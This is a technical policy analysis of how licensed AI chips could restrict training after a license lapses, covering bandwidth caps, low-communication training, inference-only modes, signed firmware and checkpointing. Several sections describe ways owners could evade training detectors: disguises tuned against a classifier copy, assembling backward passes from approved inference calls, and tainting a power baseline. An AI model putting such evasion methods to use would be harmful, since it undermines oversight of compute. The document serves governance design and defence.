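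### A trillion-weight model under a cap

In the earlier example, each pod sent 4 terabytes per step to train a model with 10^12 weights. With H = 500 and fourfold compression, the average falls 2,000-fold:

4 TB ÷ (500 × 4) = 2 GB per step

Sending 2 gigabytes takes 2 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, so the pod can easily do it during a 20-second training step. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

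The next table compares this with other settings. It assumes that pods train while they exchange data, and it leaves out any loss of quality.

| Method | Sent per step | Slowdown at 1 GB/s | 125 MB/s | 1 MB/s | 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 TB | 200 times | 1,600 times | 200,000 times | 2 million times |
| H = 500, 4-fold compression | 2 GB | none | none | 100 times | 1,000 times |
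| H = 30, 146-fold compression | 0.9 GB | none | none | 46 times | 460 times |
| H = 500, 146-fold compression | 55 MB | none | none | 2.7 times | 27 times |

The third row uses the settings from *Covenant-72B*. The last row is hypothetical because none of the large runs described below combined such a long interval with so much compression.

A developer could avoid waiting for a slow link by letting the pods train alone for longer. With fourfold compression, H, the number of steps between exchanges, would have to be about 50,000 at 1 megabyte per second and 500,000 at 100 kilobytes per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training run at about 235,000 steps, so at the slower speed a run of that length would end before the pods finished a single exchange. With 146-fold compression, H would fall to about 1,400 and 14,000.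 DiLoCo's inventors tested intervals of up to 2,000 steps on much smaller models, and Epoch AI reports that quality fell only slightly at intervals of up to 500 steps. Only the 1,400-step interval is therefore within the tested range, and the other three are well beyond it.

The 146-fold figure covers only what a pod sends. In *Covenant-72B*, every participant also downloaded the others' updates, so incoming traffic grew with the number of participants. This affects the earlier idea of letting a lapsed chip receive data quickly so that it can load models. If incoming data is unlimited, the pod only has to send its own small update through the cap. If the cap applies in both directions, the pod also has to receive the combined update through it, which at 4 bits per weight is 500 gigabytes. With H = 500, that is 1 gigabyte per step and a 50-fold slowdown at 1 megabyte per second, unless the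 developer can compress the combined update too. It would therefore be safer to give each pod a limited download budget, enough to load a model occasionally.

### Pod speed and memory

The slowdowns in the table follow from a simple formula, which applies whenever the result is above 1:

slowdown = 4W ÷ (c × H × B × t)

W is the number of weights, c the compression, B the cap in bytes per second, and t the normal time per step in seconds.

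A larger model doesn't necessarily change the result. Doubling the weights doubles the traffic, but it also doubles the time per step if each pod processes the same amount of text. A link limit slows training more for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because they do less arithmetic per token but still exchange updates for all the weights.

The speed of the pod matters more. A pod of eight H100s takes 16 times as long per step as a pod of 128, so its link has 16 times as long to send the same update. A cap that slows the large pod 100-fold would slow the small one only about sixfold. The cap should therefore be lower for small pods than for large ones.

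The pod also needs enough memory to train the whole model. At 8 to 16 bytes per weight, 128 H100s can train a model with 0.6 to 1.3 trillion weights, while eight H100s can train one with only 40 to 80 billion. *FoMoE* (2026) notes that DiLoCo and several of its successors rely on a full copy of the model at each site, and proposes a way around this requirement.

If the model doesn't fit in memory, the owner can train a smaller one on more text, but this becomes inefficient. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training on groups of about 16 H100s. A run with the equivalent of 10^26 operations produced a model only as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1×10^25 with a better balance of model size and text. Rahman, who works at MIRI, recommends that reporting rules for chip clusters cover memory as well as arithmetic, and the same reasoning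 applies to pods.

The owner can also split one model across pods, but then the pods have to exchange intermediate results at every step, however large H is. Suppose two pods of 128 H100s share a model with 2 trillion weights. In 20 seconds they process about 170,000 tokens, and at 32 kilobytes per token each pod sends the other about 5.6 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, that slows training 280-fold. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research has compressed this kind of traffic up to 100-fold while training a model with 8 billion weights. The same compression here would cut the slowdown to about threefold. Larger models also need less communication relative to computation, since *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) cites a finding that computation grows with the cube of a model's width and communication only with the square.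 Splitting the model is therefore another threat to a limit of 1 megabyte per second, although Pluralis's model was much smaller than the one in this example.

### Evidence from training runs

Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights with careful tuning, then checked their predictions on models of 4 and 10 billion. With eight copies and H = 30, the loss (the model's average error in predicting text) was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model, with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training, and four did 0.3% worse. Longer intervals also did less harm to larger models. This trend counts against link limits, because the largest models are the ones regulators most want to prevent.

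Google's 2026 tests support the same conclusion. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion weights across eight separate groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training. One model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% for the ordinarily trained version, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

Other developers have trained models over the internet:

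| Run | Weights | Training operations | Groups of chips | Steps between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | up to 14 | 100 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | 17 on average | 30 |

The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model in stretches of about 38 minutes, each followed by about eight minutes of exchanging updates. Covenant-72B, a much larger model, needed only 70 seconds of exchange for every 20 minutes of training. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as much text, but it did worse on some other tests. Low-communication training can also go badly. Psyche Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on the test's four-choice questions.

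Covenant-72B is the best evidence against a cap of 1 megabyte per second, at least for small pods. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The compression settings imply that each participant sent about 2 gigabytes per round, while the reported upload speed and exchange time imply about 1 gigabyte. Spread over 20 minutes, that is 0.8 to 1.7 megabytes per second. If outgoing data had been capped at 1 megabyte per second and the participants had kept training during the exchange, the run would have taken at most about 1.7 times as long.

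In May 2026, Rahman called Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. GPT-6 Astra's training took roughly 2,000 times as many operations. That gap mostly reflects how few chips these projects have, so it is weaker evidence that link limits work than its size suggests. Epoch AI expected that bandwidth would not limit training over the internet anytime soon. It mainly doubted that developers could gather enough computing power, which a company with 100,000 lapsed chips already has.

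Such a company also has an easier task than volunteers on the internet. McDougall and colleagues list three things that large-scale training normally relies on: fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. A link limit removes only the first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that connect their own distant data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run of the second kind, spread over a dozen sites. The owner of a fleet whose license has lapsed would have a large company's chips, but the links between them would be slower than many home internet connections.

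### The cost of using many pods

The tests above used at most about 20 groups of chips, but 100,000 chips in pods of 128 would form about 780. Epoch AI calculated from Charles and colleagues' results that splitting training across eight groups instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. If the loss grows at the same rate, 780 pods would need about 3.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. A run of 10^27 operations would then take 2.9 years instead of 289 days, even if the links caused no delay.

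This penalty comes on top of the slowdowns in the table. In the hypothetical last row, the total slowdown would be about 10 times at 1 megabyte per second and 100 times at 100 kilobytes per second, so the stricter cap would just meet the 100-times benchmark. But this extrapolates results from eight groups to 780, and the penalty may be smaller for larger models.

Rahman's simulation also suggests that the strictness of the cap is decisive. The next table shows the cheapest hardware he found for a run equivalent to 10^25 operations within about two years, with groups of at most 16 H100s or their equivalent.

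| Bandwidth per group | Groups needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 12.5 MB/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.75 MB/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 1.25 MB/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

The last step is so steep partly because the simulated developer switches to splitting a larger model across pairs of groups, which also produces a better model. Rahman fitted his formulas to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, so the exact penalties are uncertain. He assumed groups synchronize far more often than every 500 training steps, and a developer who could safely wait longer would face a smaller penalty.

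### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop with link limits, because most pods only receive weights and return text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. It used asynchronous reinforcement learning, which lets machines keep working with a model that is often two to five updates old, so they don't have to stop when new weights arrive slowly. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that trained the model.

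The text needs little bandwidth. At two bytes per token, a rack that writes 100,000 tokens per second sends 200 kilobytes per second. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would halve this, but would also halve what a busy rack could send to customers.

The larger obstacle is delivering new weights, which takes almost 12 days at 1 megabyte per second for a trillion-weight model. Whether an owner can overcome it again depends on the rule for incoming data. If lapsed pods can download freely, an owner who still has a few licensed chips could update the model on those and let the lapsed pods produce attempts. If the pods can download only one full model a month, their copy would soon be badly outdated. LoRA could get around such a limit because its updates are much smaller.

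*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reaches a similar conclusion for data centers under inspection. Its author expects that limiting communication alone would hardly slow reinforcement learning, and that inspectors would also have to check what the servers are computing. Inspectors can't do that for a lapsed chip whose location is unknown.

### How long link limits will work

Ansari quotes a warning from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, that the usefulness of networking limits is "increasingly questionable". Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research showing that large-scale training can manage with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That is a strong argument against mild limits. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, however, a hundredfold reduction still leaves the trillion-weight example 2,000 times slower than normal,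 so the argument against such a strict cap depends on the larger reductions that have appeared since. O'Gara and colleagues call fast communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the best models, an assumption DiLoCo weakens. They also list adapting to future technological change among the challenges for hardware controls.

Scher and Thiergart, however, chose their limit of 125 kilobytes per second with low-communication methods in mind. Sarbakysh and Moskvin still consider strict limits promising, although they warn that better methods may eventually work within them. Rahman dismisses caps on ordinary internet connections because anyone with that much hardware can afford a better connection. But he thinks that fixed pods enforced by the chips themselves would block the traffic DiLoCo needs. That holds only if the pod's remaining link to the outside is slow enough.

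These positions are mostly compatible once the size of the cap is clear. The cap can't go below what customers need, about 200 kilobytes per second for a busy rack that serves text. To train the trillion-weight model without waiting, a pod would need to send about 100 megabytes per second with H = 500 and fourfold compression, or 46 megabytes per second with Covenant-72B's settings. The hypothetical combination needs only 2.7 megabytes per second, about 14 times what text service needs. If training methods close that gap, no cap can block training and still allow full text service.

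They may well close it, because developers have other reasons to improve these methods. Douillard and colleagues wanted training to survive hardware failures. In their simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run. *SPICE* (November 2026) reports faster training than the methods it tested against at every bandwidth, though only for models of up to 551 million weights on a single machine.

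An experiment could settle much of the dispute. A skilled team would get several dozen pods with enforced caps on communication in both directions and could use any training method. The team would measure how much longer it takes to match a model from an unrestricted run on the same chips. The caps would have to scale with pod size, so a test with eight H100s per pod would need a cap of about 60 kilobytes per second to represent 1 megabyte per second for a pod of 128. If training took more than 100 times as long at several model sizes, and the slowdown didn't shrink as the models grew, strict limits would be a sound choice against pre-training for the time being. If the team reduced the slowdown to a factor of ten, a designer would need a lower cap or a different lapsed mode.

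## Allowing inference but not training

During a pause in frontier training, a chip whose license has lapsed would ideally still run inference at full speed but be unable to train any model. This mode would burden law-abiding owners less than any other, but it is also the hardest to build because training and inference use the same kinds of calculation.

### The same arithmetic

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, are part of the forward pass, which predicts the next token and is the same calculation as prefill. The other four are part of the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights.

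The backward pass is also made of matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. In the backward pass, it receives a matrix D of corrections to its outputs and calculates two things:

corrections for the layer before = D × Wᵀ

gradient for the weights = Xᵀ × D

The raised T means that the matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. Each multiplication takes as many operations as the forward one, so the total is six operations per weight. Banning multiplication by transposed matrices would also block inference, which uses it to compare each token with earlier ones. The final step, which adjusts the weights, needs additions, multiplications and square roots, and so does inference.

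Scher and Thiergart say it is difficult to identify large training runs at the chip level, since all AI workloads "consist of basic arithmetic operations". A designer therefore can't block training by banning an instruction. Making the weights read-only isn't enough on its own, because the chip's memory holds only numbers, and an owner could write the adjusted weights to an area meant for intermediate results.

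Three approaches remain. The chip could detect training by its overall pattern, run only approved programs, or run any program but lose access to the resources that training needs most.

### Recognizing training by its pattern

The literature often cites an accuracy of 95% for recognizing workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reported that classifiers trained on data from MIT's Supercloud, a university computing cluster, could distinguish AI workloads with that accuracy, and Ansari repeats the figure as the accuracy for identifying AI training. But the original experiment, described in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), used readings such as power draw and memory use to identify which type of neural network a job was running. The data came from 3,430 jobs that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT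 Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, describe as AI training jobs, which the researchers had run and labeled themselves. Because the experiment included no inference and no one trying to hide anything, the 95% figure is little evidence that training could be told apart from inference on a lapsed chip.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) provide better evidence in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine built-in readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The distinction has a physical basis, because training adds a backward pass and so takes about three times as much computation as only reading the same text.

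They then tried to defeat their own classifier in five rounds, retraining it after each one. In the last round, the evaders could study the classifier. One disguise ran a copy of it and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% of cases that used a new tactic. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because of the traffic between chips. That is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, although the tests used at most eight.

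An owner who controls the software can also falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of current measurements. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing and memory measurements that don't depend on trusted firmware. In a chip whose license has lapsed, the firmware would have to read the sensors itself, over a path that the owner can't tamper with.

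Disguising training as inference slows it down. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might make training look like inference by running it 20% slower, a figure they give as an example and didn't measure. At that speed, the 289-day run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips would take 361 days. Gargiulo and Kulp measured speed losses of 28% to 69% for four disguises, which would stretch the same run to between 1.1 and 2.6 years. Their improved detector still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which mixed occasional LoRA updates into ordinary inference, escaped detection more often until they added a rule to detect the dip in power.

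These results are good enough for an inspector, who can investigate a suspicious reading, but much less suitable for a chip that has to restrict training automatically. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows without training. If such errors were spread evenly, a chip that never trained a model would have about 88 false alarms a day. If it slowed down for an hour after each one, it would almost never run at full speed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

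Evaders can also test disguises on a lapsed chip as often as they like. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone who doesn't mind being caught can keep modifying a forbidden workload until it passes, and the owner of a lapsed chip can tell from its speed whether a disguise has worked. Rahman and Tajdari could retrain their classifier after every round, but nobody can make the owner of a lapsed chip install a new version. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to such gaming as unsolved, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives workload classification only a supplementary role. The 2026 experiments have made more progress on the problem for inspectors than for chips that must classify workloads on their own.

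### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent for an automatic, workload-specific throttle is one Nvidia built against cryptocurrency miners, who were buying up its gaming cards. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with software that detected features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, while games ran normally.

The next month, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit on that card. It began adding a revised limiter to other cards in May 2021. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 publicly available software restored all of it on most cards.

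Training is probably harder to restrict than Ethereum mining. Miners all had to perform one fixed calculation, or the network would reject their results, whereas a developer can rewrite a training program in many ways. A factor of two is also far below the 100-times benchmark. On the other hand, Nvidia designed the limiter for consumer cards, without the tamper protection that a licensing scheme would need.

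### Running only approved programs

A chip whose license has lapsed could run only approved programs, rather than guessing what each program does. The most developed proposal for enforcing such rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block them. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

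The design already has a place for a lapsed mode. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose license expires could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules. Their example is a limit on the number of connected chips, but the rules could also allow only inference. Such a mode might work as follows:

1. While the license is current, the owner submits an inference program. The approvers check it and sign its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
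2. After the lapse, the guarantee processor passes a program to the chip only if its hash carries a valid signature.
3. The processor loads the model's weights and blocks any later change to them. It can also require a signature for the weights.
4. Only finished output, such as text, may leave the chip. Intermediate results stay inside.

Without the last two steps, an owner could use a genuine inference program to do the matrix multiplications needed for training. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so an owner who loaded Wᵀ as the weights and D as the inputs would get one of the two products in the backward pass. Loading D as the weights and Xᵀ as the inputs would give the other. If the program returned these products, the owner could assemble a training step from permitted inference requests.

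Petrie and Aarne describe four ways for a guarantee processor to check work. It could keep logs for auditors, scan ordinary programs for suspicious patterns, compare each operation with a list the developer declared in advance, or allow access only through a restricted set of software functions. Logs are of little use if auditors can't find the chip, and scanning has the weaknesses of any classifier. A fixed list suits simple models, but it can't describe the operations of the many large models that choose which weights to use for each token as they run. Restricted functions fit a lapsed chip best because, although they allow less, they leave the processor much less to check.

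#### Who signs, and how updates work

Who signs new firmware depends on what the mechanism is for. For export controls, one government could sign alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that such a mechanism need not be trusted internationally, although openness about what it does would still help. For a treaty, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose in *Interim Report* (2024) that the processor accept new firmware only if a quorum has signed it, say five of seven named parties. The owner could compile the firmware from published code to check that it contains nothing else. Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could need different signers.

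The interim report also suggests that each chip stop working unless it installs an update about every three months. That would keep the rules current, but it would also let the signers impose ever harsher ones. As a safeguard, the chip could always return to one permanently approved version with baseline rules.

If approval for an inference program is permanent and someone finds a flaw in the program that makes training possible, owners can exploit the flaw on every lapsed chip forever. If the approvers can withdraw approval, they can block the flawed program, but they can also shut down an owner's services. One compromise would be to let approvals last for a year or two after the license lapses. Owners would then have time to resolve a dispute, and approval for a flawed program would eventually expire.

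Allowing only approved programs has other drawbacks. A university with an unusual model would need a signature for it before the lapse, and so would a weather service that runs its forecasts on the same chips. Companies couldn't fix a bug in their own software without getting new approval. These drawbacks are small for short lapses, since a service can run for some weeks on its last approved version.

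None of this is ready. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a prototype made from standard components for under $5,000 per unit, but they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work on built-in hardware, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips without it to become irrelevant to frontier development. Add-on hardware could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. Baker and colleagues consider similar devices promising but say that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

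### Comparing the chip with an inspected baseline

Scher and Thiergart suggest a less intrusive method. An inspector reads the code on a set of chips, confirms that it is inference, and records the chips' power draw. Afterward, the inspector only has to check that the power draw still matches the recording. An evader then has to imitate the power draw of that particular service, which is harder than merely looking unlike training.

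Kimpson (2026) published the first test of this idea in November, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. He trained his detector only on permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle). It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, while the chip was idle and throttling it would have harmed nobody.

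The monitor's weak point is the recording used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an operator would notice at once. A dishonest owner could cause a worse failure by secretly training during the inspection. When the 28-minute recording included 90 seconds of training, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

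For a lapsed chip, the sensor and the recording would have to be inside the tamper-proof package, because a smuggler won't attach a probe. Each new model or major software change would also need another inspection. Kimpson didn't test owners who tune their disguise to the detector, and the owner of a lapsed chip would have plenty of time to do so. The method therefore suits known data centers under a treaty much better than chips whose location is unknown.

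### Making training inefficient

A designer can also let the owner run any program but restrict the resources that training uses most heavily. The designer can borrow two such restrictions from the other lapsed modes. An arithmetic limit slows training more than small-batch decoding, and a link limit hinders training across pods but still lets each pod serve customers.

Combining a bandwidth cap with an arithmetic limit helps less than multiplying their slowdowns would suggest. For the trillion-weight model trained with rare exchanges and strong compression, a cap of 1 megabyte per second slows training by a factor of 2.7. If the chips also keep only 10% of their arithmetic, each step takes ten times as long, which gives the link enough time to carry the same update without causing any delay. The total slowdown is therefore a factor of 10 rather than 27. The extra computation needed to train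 across 780 pods raises this to about 37, which would turn the 289-day run into one of 29 years. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, the total is about 100, and the arithmetic limit adds nothing.

The combination is still worthwhile because each limit covers a weakness of the other. If developers learn to train with even less communication, the tenfold arithmetic limit still applies. It also slows experiments that fit inside one pod, which a link limit doesn't affect. The arithmetic limit doesn't restrict the size of an owner's fleet, but the link limit makes it harder to use many pods together. With both limits, chips process customers' prompts more slowly and, when busy, generate answers more slowly too.

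Finer controls inside the chip might separate the workloads better. In simulations of an A100, Ma and Forzani found that shrinking the L2 cache, which all the cores share, to an eighth of its size cut prefill speed by 80% and barely affected decode. Adding delay to the cache slowed decode much more than prefill. Training's large matrix multiplications resemble those in prefill, so a smaller cache might slow training about fivefold. The circuits would be cheap and would take effect in well under a millisecond. But a fivefold slowdown is a weak restriction, developers might rewrite their software to need less cache, and processing long prompts would slow down as much as training.

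Scher and Thiergart give Groq's chips and Amazon's Inferentia as examples of chips made especially for inference, but warn that owners could probably repurpose some inference chips for training without much effort. A chip that can perform operations only in a rigid order might be safer. But a licensed training chip has to be flexible until its license lapses, so the manufacturer would have to add a separate, rigid inference circuit and switch off everything else at the lapse. The extra circuit would waste space on the chip while the license is valid.

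### What inference-only chips can still contribute

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly, and a lapsed chip could run inference at full speed but couldn't perform a backward pass. Its owner could still use it to improve AI models.

#### Reinforcement learning

No classifier can flag the chips that produce attempts for reinforcement learning, because those chips run only inference. Published figures for reinforcement learning's share of training computation vary widely. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the later stages of training its V3.2 model, which include reinforcement learning, had used more than 10% as much computation as pre-training. If four-fifths of that computation goes to producing attempts, as in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, inference-only chips could do about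 40% of the computation in a training run like Grok 4's and about 7% in one like V3.2's.

The owner needs a few chips that can still train. At the same four-to-one ratio, 10,000 licensed chips could use 40,000 lapsed ones and do five times as much reinforcement learning as they could alone.

A designer can block this by requiring signed weights, because the model changes after every few updates and nobody would sign each version. A chip with a lapsed license could then serve only the models it had before the lapse.

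#### Synthetic data and distillation

Signed weights don't stop an existing model from generating training data for the next one. A developer can have the existing model solve problems, then train the next one on the correct solutions. A developer can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which is called distillation.

The 30-billion-weight model from the roofline example can produce up to 1,650 tokens per second on an H100 with only 10% of its arithmetic throughput. At that rate, 100,000 chips could generate 14 trillion tokens of text a day, close to the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. Much of this text would be repetitive, so it would be far less valuable for training than its volume suggests. Somebody would also have to train on it, and if every license in the world had lapsed, owners could only store the text until the pause ended.

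#### Training with forward passes alone

Developers can also train a model without a backward pass. In evolution strategies, software makes many copies of a model, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and scores how well the copies perform. It then moves the original weights toward the changes that scored well:

new weights = old weights + (a ÷ n) × sum of (score × random change)

Here n is the number of copies and a sets the step size. Each copy's score comes from inference and is negative if the copy does worse than average.

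The method needs almost no communication between pods, so link limits don't stop it, however strict they are. Two pods that start from the same random seed can generate the same changes, so each pod only has to send its scores, which take a few bytes per copy.

Each trial yields only one number, whereas a backward pass yields a correction for every weight. If a model has a trillion weights, a million random trials explore only a millionth of the possible directions of change, so the method is far too slow for ordinary pre-training of a large model. Fine-tuning is easier because a trained model often needs only a small adjustment, and researchers have fine-tuned models with billions of weights this way. A lapsed chip that accepts any weights could therefore still adapt a model to a new task.

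#### Research by AI agents

AI agents can use inference to write training software, read papers, design experiments and look for better algorithms. A chip can't distinguish a customer's request from one sent by the owner's research department.

The table shows which uses remain for an owner whose lapsed chips run only approved programs, with and without a signature for the weights.

| Use | Any weights allowed | Only signed weights allowed |
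|---|---|---|
| Attempts for reinforcement learning | Yes | Only with an outdated model |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Yes | Yes, from existing models |
| Evolution strategies | Yes, but inefficient | No |
| Research by AI agents | Yes | Yes, with existing models |

### Slowing pre-training and slowing AI progress

An inference-only mode could stop the training of larger models without stopping AI progress. If AI agents running on lapsed chips raised the pace of algorithmic progress from 1.7-fold to threefold a year, the restriction on training would delay an owner of 100,000 chips at r = 1% by almost four years less than the intended 8.9 years.

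Testing new algorithms requires training models. Restricting lapsed chips to approved programs would prevent even the small experiments that pods with slow links would allow. Owners could still experiment on other hardware, such as gaming cards, but only on a small scale. Strict inference-only enforcement might therefore slow algorithmic research more than link limits do, even though it leaves the chips at full speed.

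If the authority fears what a much larger model might be able to do, preventing that model's pre-training addresses the danger directly, and further work on existing models may be acceptable. If the authority wants to stop AI capabilities from growing at all, it would also have to restrict what companies do with inference, and no published mechanism could enforce that restriction on the chip.

The main argument for accepting these gaps is that services keep running. An authority that knows how much damage a full halt would do may hesitate to let licenses lapse, and its threat to do so won't be very credible. If customers hardly noticed a lapse, the authority could withhold licenses earlier and for longer. Companies would also have less reason to tamper with chips that still earned money, although that income could pay for a larger training run after the pause.

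Foreign buyers who fear an American kill switch might also accept this mode more readily than a full halt, because a refused license would delay their next model but leave their existing services running.

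## Interrupting running jobs and saving their state

Most chips will be in the middle of a job when their licenses run out. The 2024 design by Petrie has no step for saving the work in a chip's memory before the chip halts. An orderly stop would require almost nothing of the authority. Most of the methods for it already exist because large training runs break down every few hours.

### The procedure in order

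The chip, its host and the software that manages the job could handle a lapse in seven steps:

1. Warning: The chip reports its remaining allowance to the host. The job software alerts the operator days, hours and finally minutes before the allowance runs out.
2. Check for a successor: A few minutes before the end, the chip looks for a stored license that can follow the current one. If it finds one, it switches over at zero and the job never stops.
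3. Last checkpoint: If there is no successor, the job software saves the job while the license is still valid.
4. Drain window: For a few minutes the chip accepts no new work, but data can still leave its memory.
5. Restricted state: The chip enters its lapsed mode.
6. Renewal: The owner loads a valid license, and the chip lifts the restrictions.
7. Restart: The job software confirms that every chip in the job has a license, loads the checkpoint and resumes.

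Petrie's chip checks for a successor license only when the meter reaches zero. Checking a few minutes earlier doesn't weaken security, and it lets the job software determine in time whether it needs to save. The first three steps need no protection against tampering, since an owner who disabled them would only lose work. The chip itself must enforce the drain window and the restricted state.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job for a model with 501 billion weights that crashed when some of the software's login credentials expired. The engineers made the software retry its requests for new credentials. These credentials were unrelated to chip licenses, but forgetting to renew a license would have the same effect.

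### One lapsed chip can stop thousands

Ordinary training combines gradients across chips at every step, so if one chip stops, the others wait until a timeout ends the job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) notes that a single failed accelerator may force a restart of the entire job.

Renewals therefore have to be very reliable. If each renewal fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N chips lapses is:

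1 − (1 − p)^N

If each chip has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to renew its license, the chance that at least one of 16,384 chips lapses at a given renewal is about 15%. If the chips renew daily and a single lapse stops the job, it would stop roughly once a week, which is tolerable for a run that hardware faults already interrupt several times a day. If the chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 per chip, about 16 chips would lapse every day and the job would almost never get through a renewal.

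It also helps if all the licenses in a job expire together. Otherwise, failed renewals can stop the job several times, each requiring a separate restart. Petrie's licenses are hard to synchronize because they are measured in clock cycles, and chips don't all run at the same speed. A 1% difference in clock speed shifts the end of a 7.7-day license by almost two hours. During Llama 3's training, throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips' clocks. A replacement chip that joined halfway through would also have a newer license than the rest. The job software can handle these differences by treating the lowest remaining allowance on any chip as the whole job's allowance. A shared expiry date would be simpler, but it requires a secure clock.

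Spare chips protect a job against isolated lapses if the spares have their own licenses. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with eight accelerators each, where 60 servers trained a model and three were spares. The spares were often unavailable because operators had used the extra capacity to set aside servers they suspected of running slowly. Spares don't help if every license in the building lapses at once.

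Newer training software can keep running when some chips stop. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Meta tested on 98,000 accelerators. It divides them into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group stops and the others continue. The repaired group then copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. One lapsed chip would therefore temporarily slow a job by 5% to 10%. To benefit, an owner should give all the chips in a group the same expiry date and stagger the dates between groups, so that a missed renewal stops only one group.

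### The size of a checkpoint

A checkpoint contains much more than the model's weights. A common training setup needs about 14 bytes per weight: two for the 16-bit weight used in calculations, four for a more precise copy, and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. A trillion-weight model therefore has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes.

Published figures are close to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out the 16-bit copy, so it gives 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight. The Lablup cluster saved about 1.3 terabytes for 102 billion weights, or just under 13 bytes per weight. Beam's pre-training checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per weight, and its reinforcement learning checkpoints were nearly twice as large.

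The time to save is the size divided by the speed of the storage system:

14 TB ÷ 100 GB/s = 140 seconds

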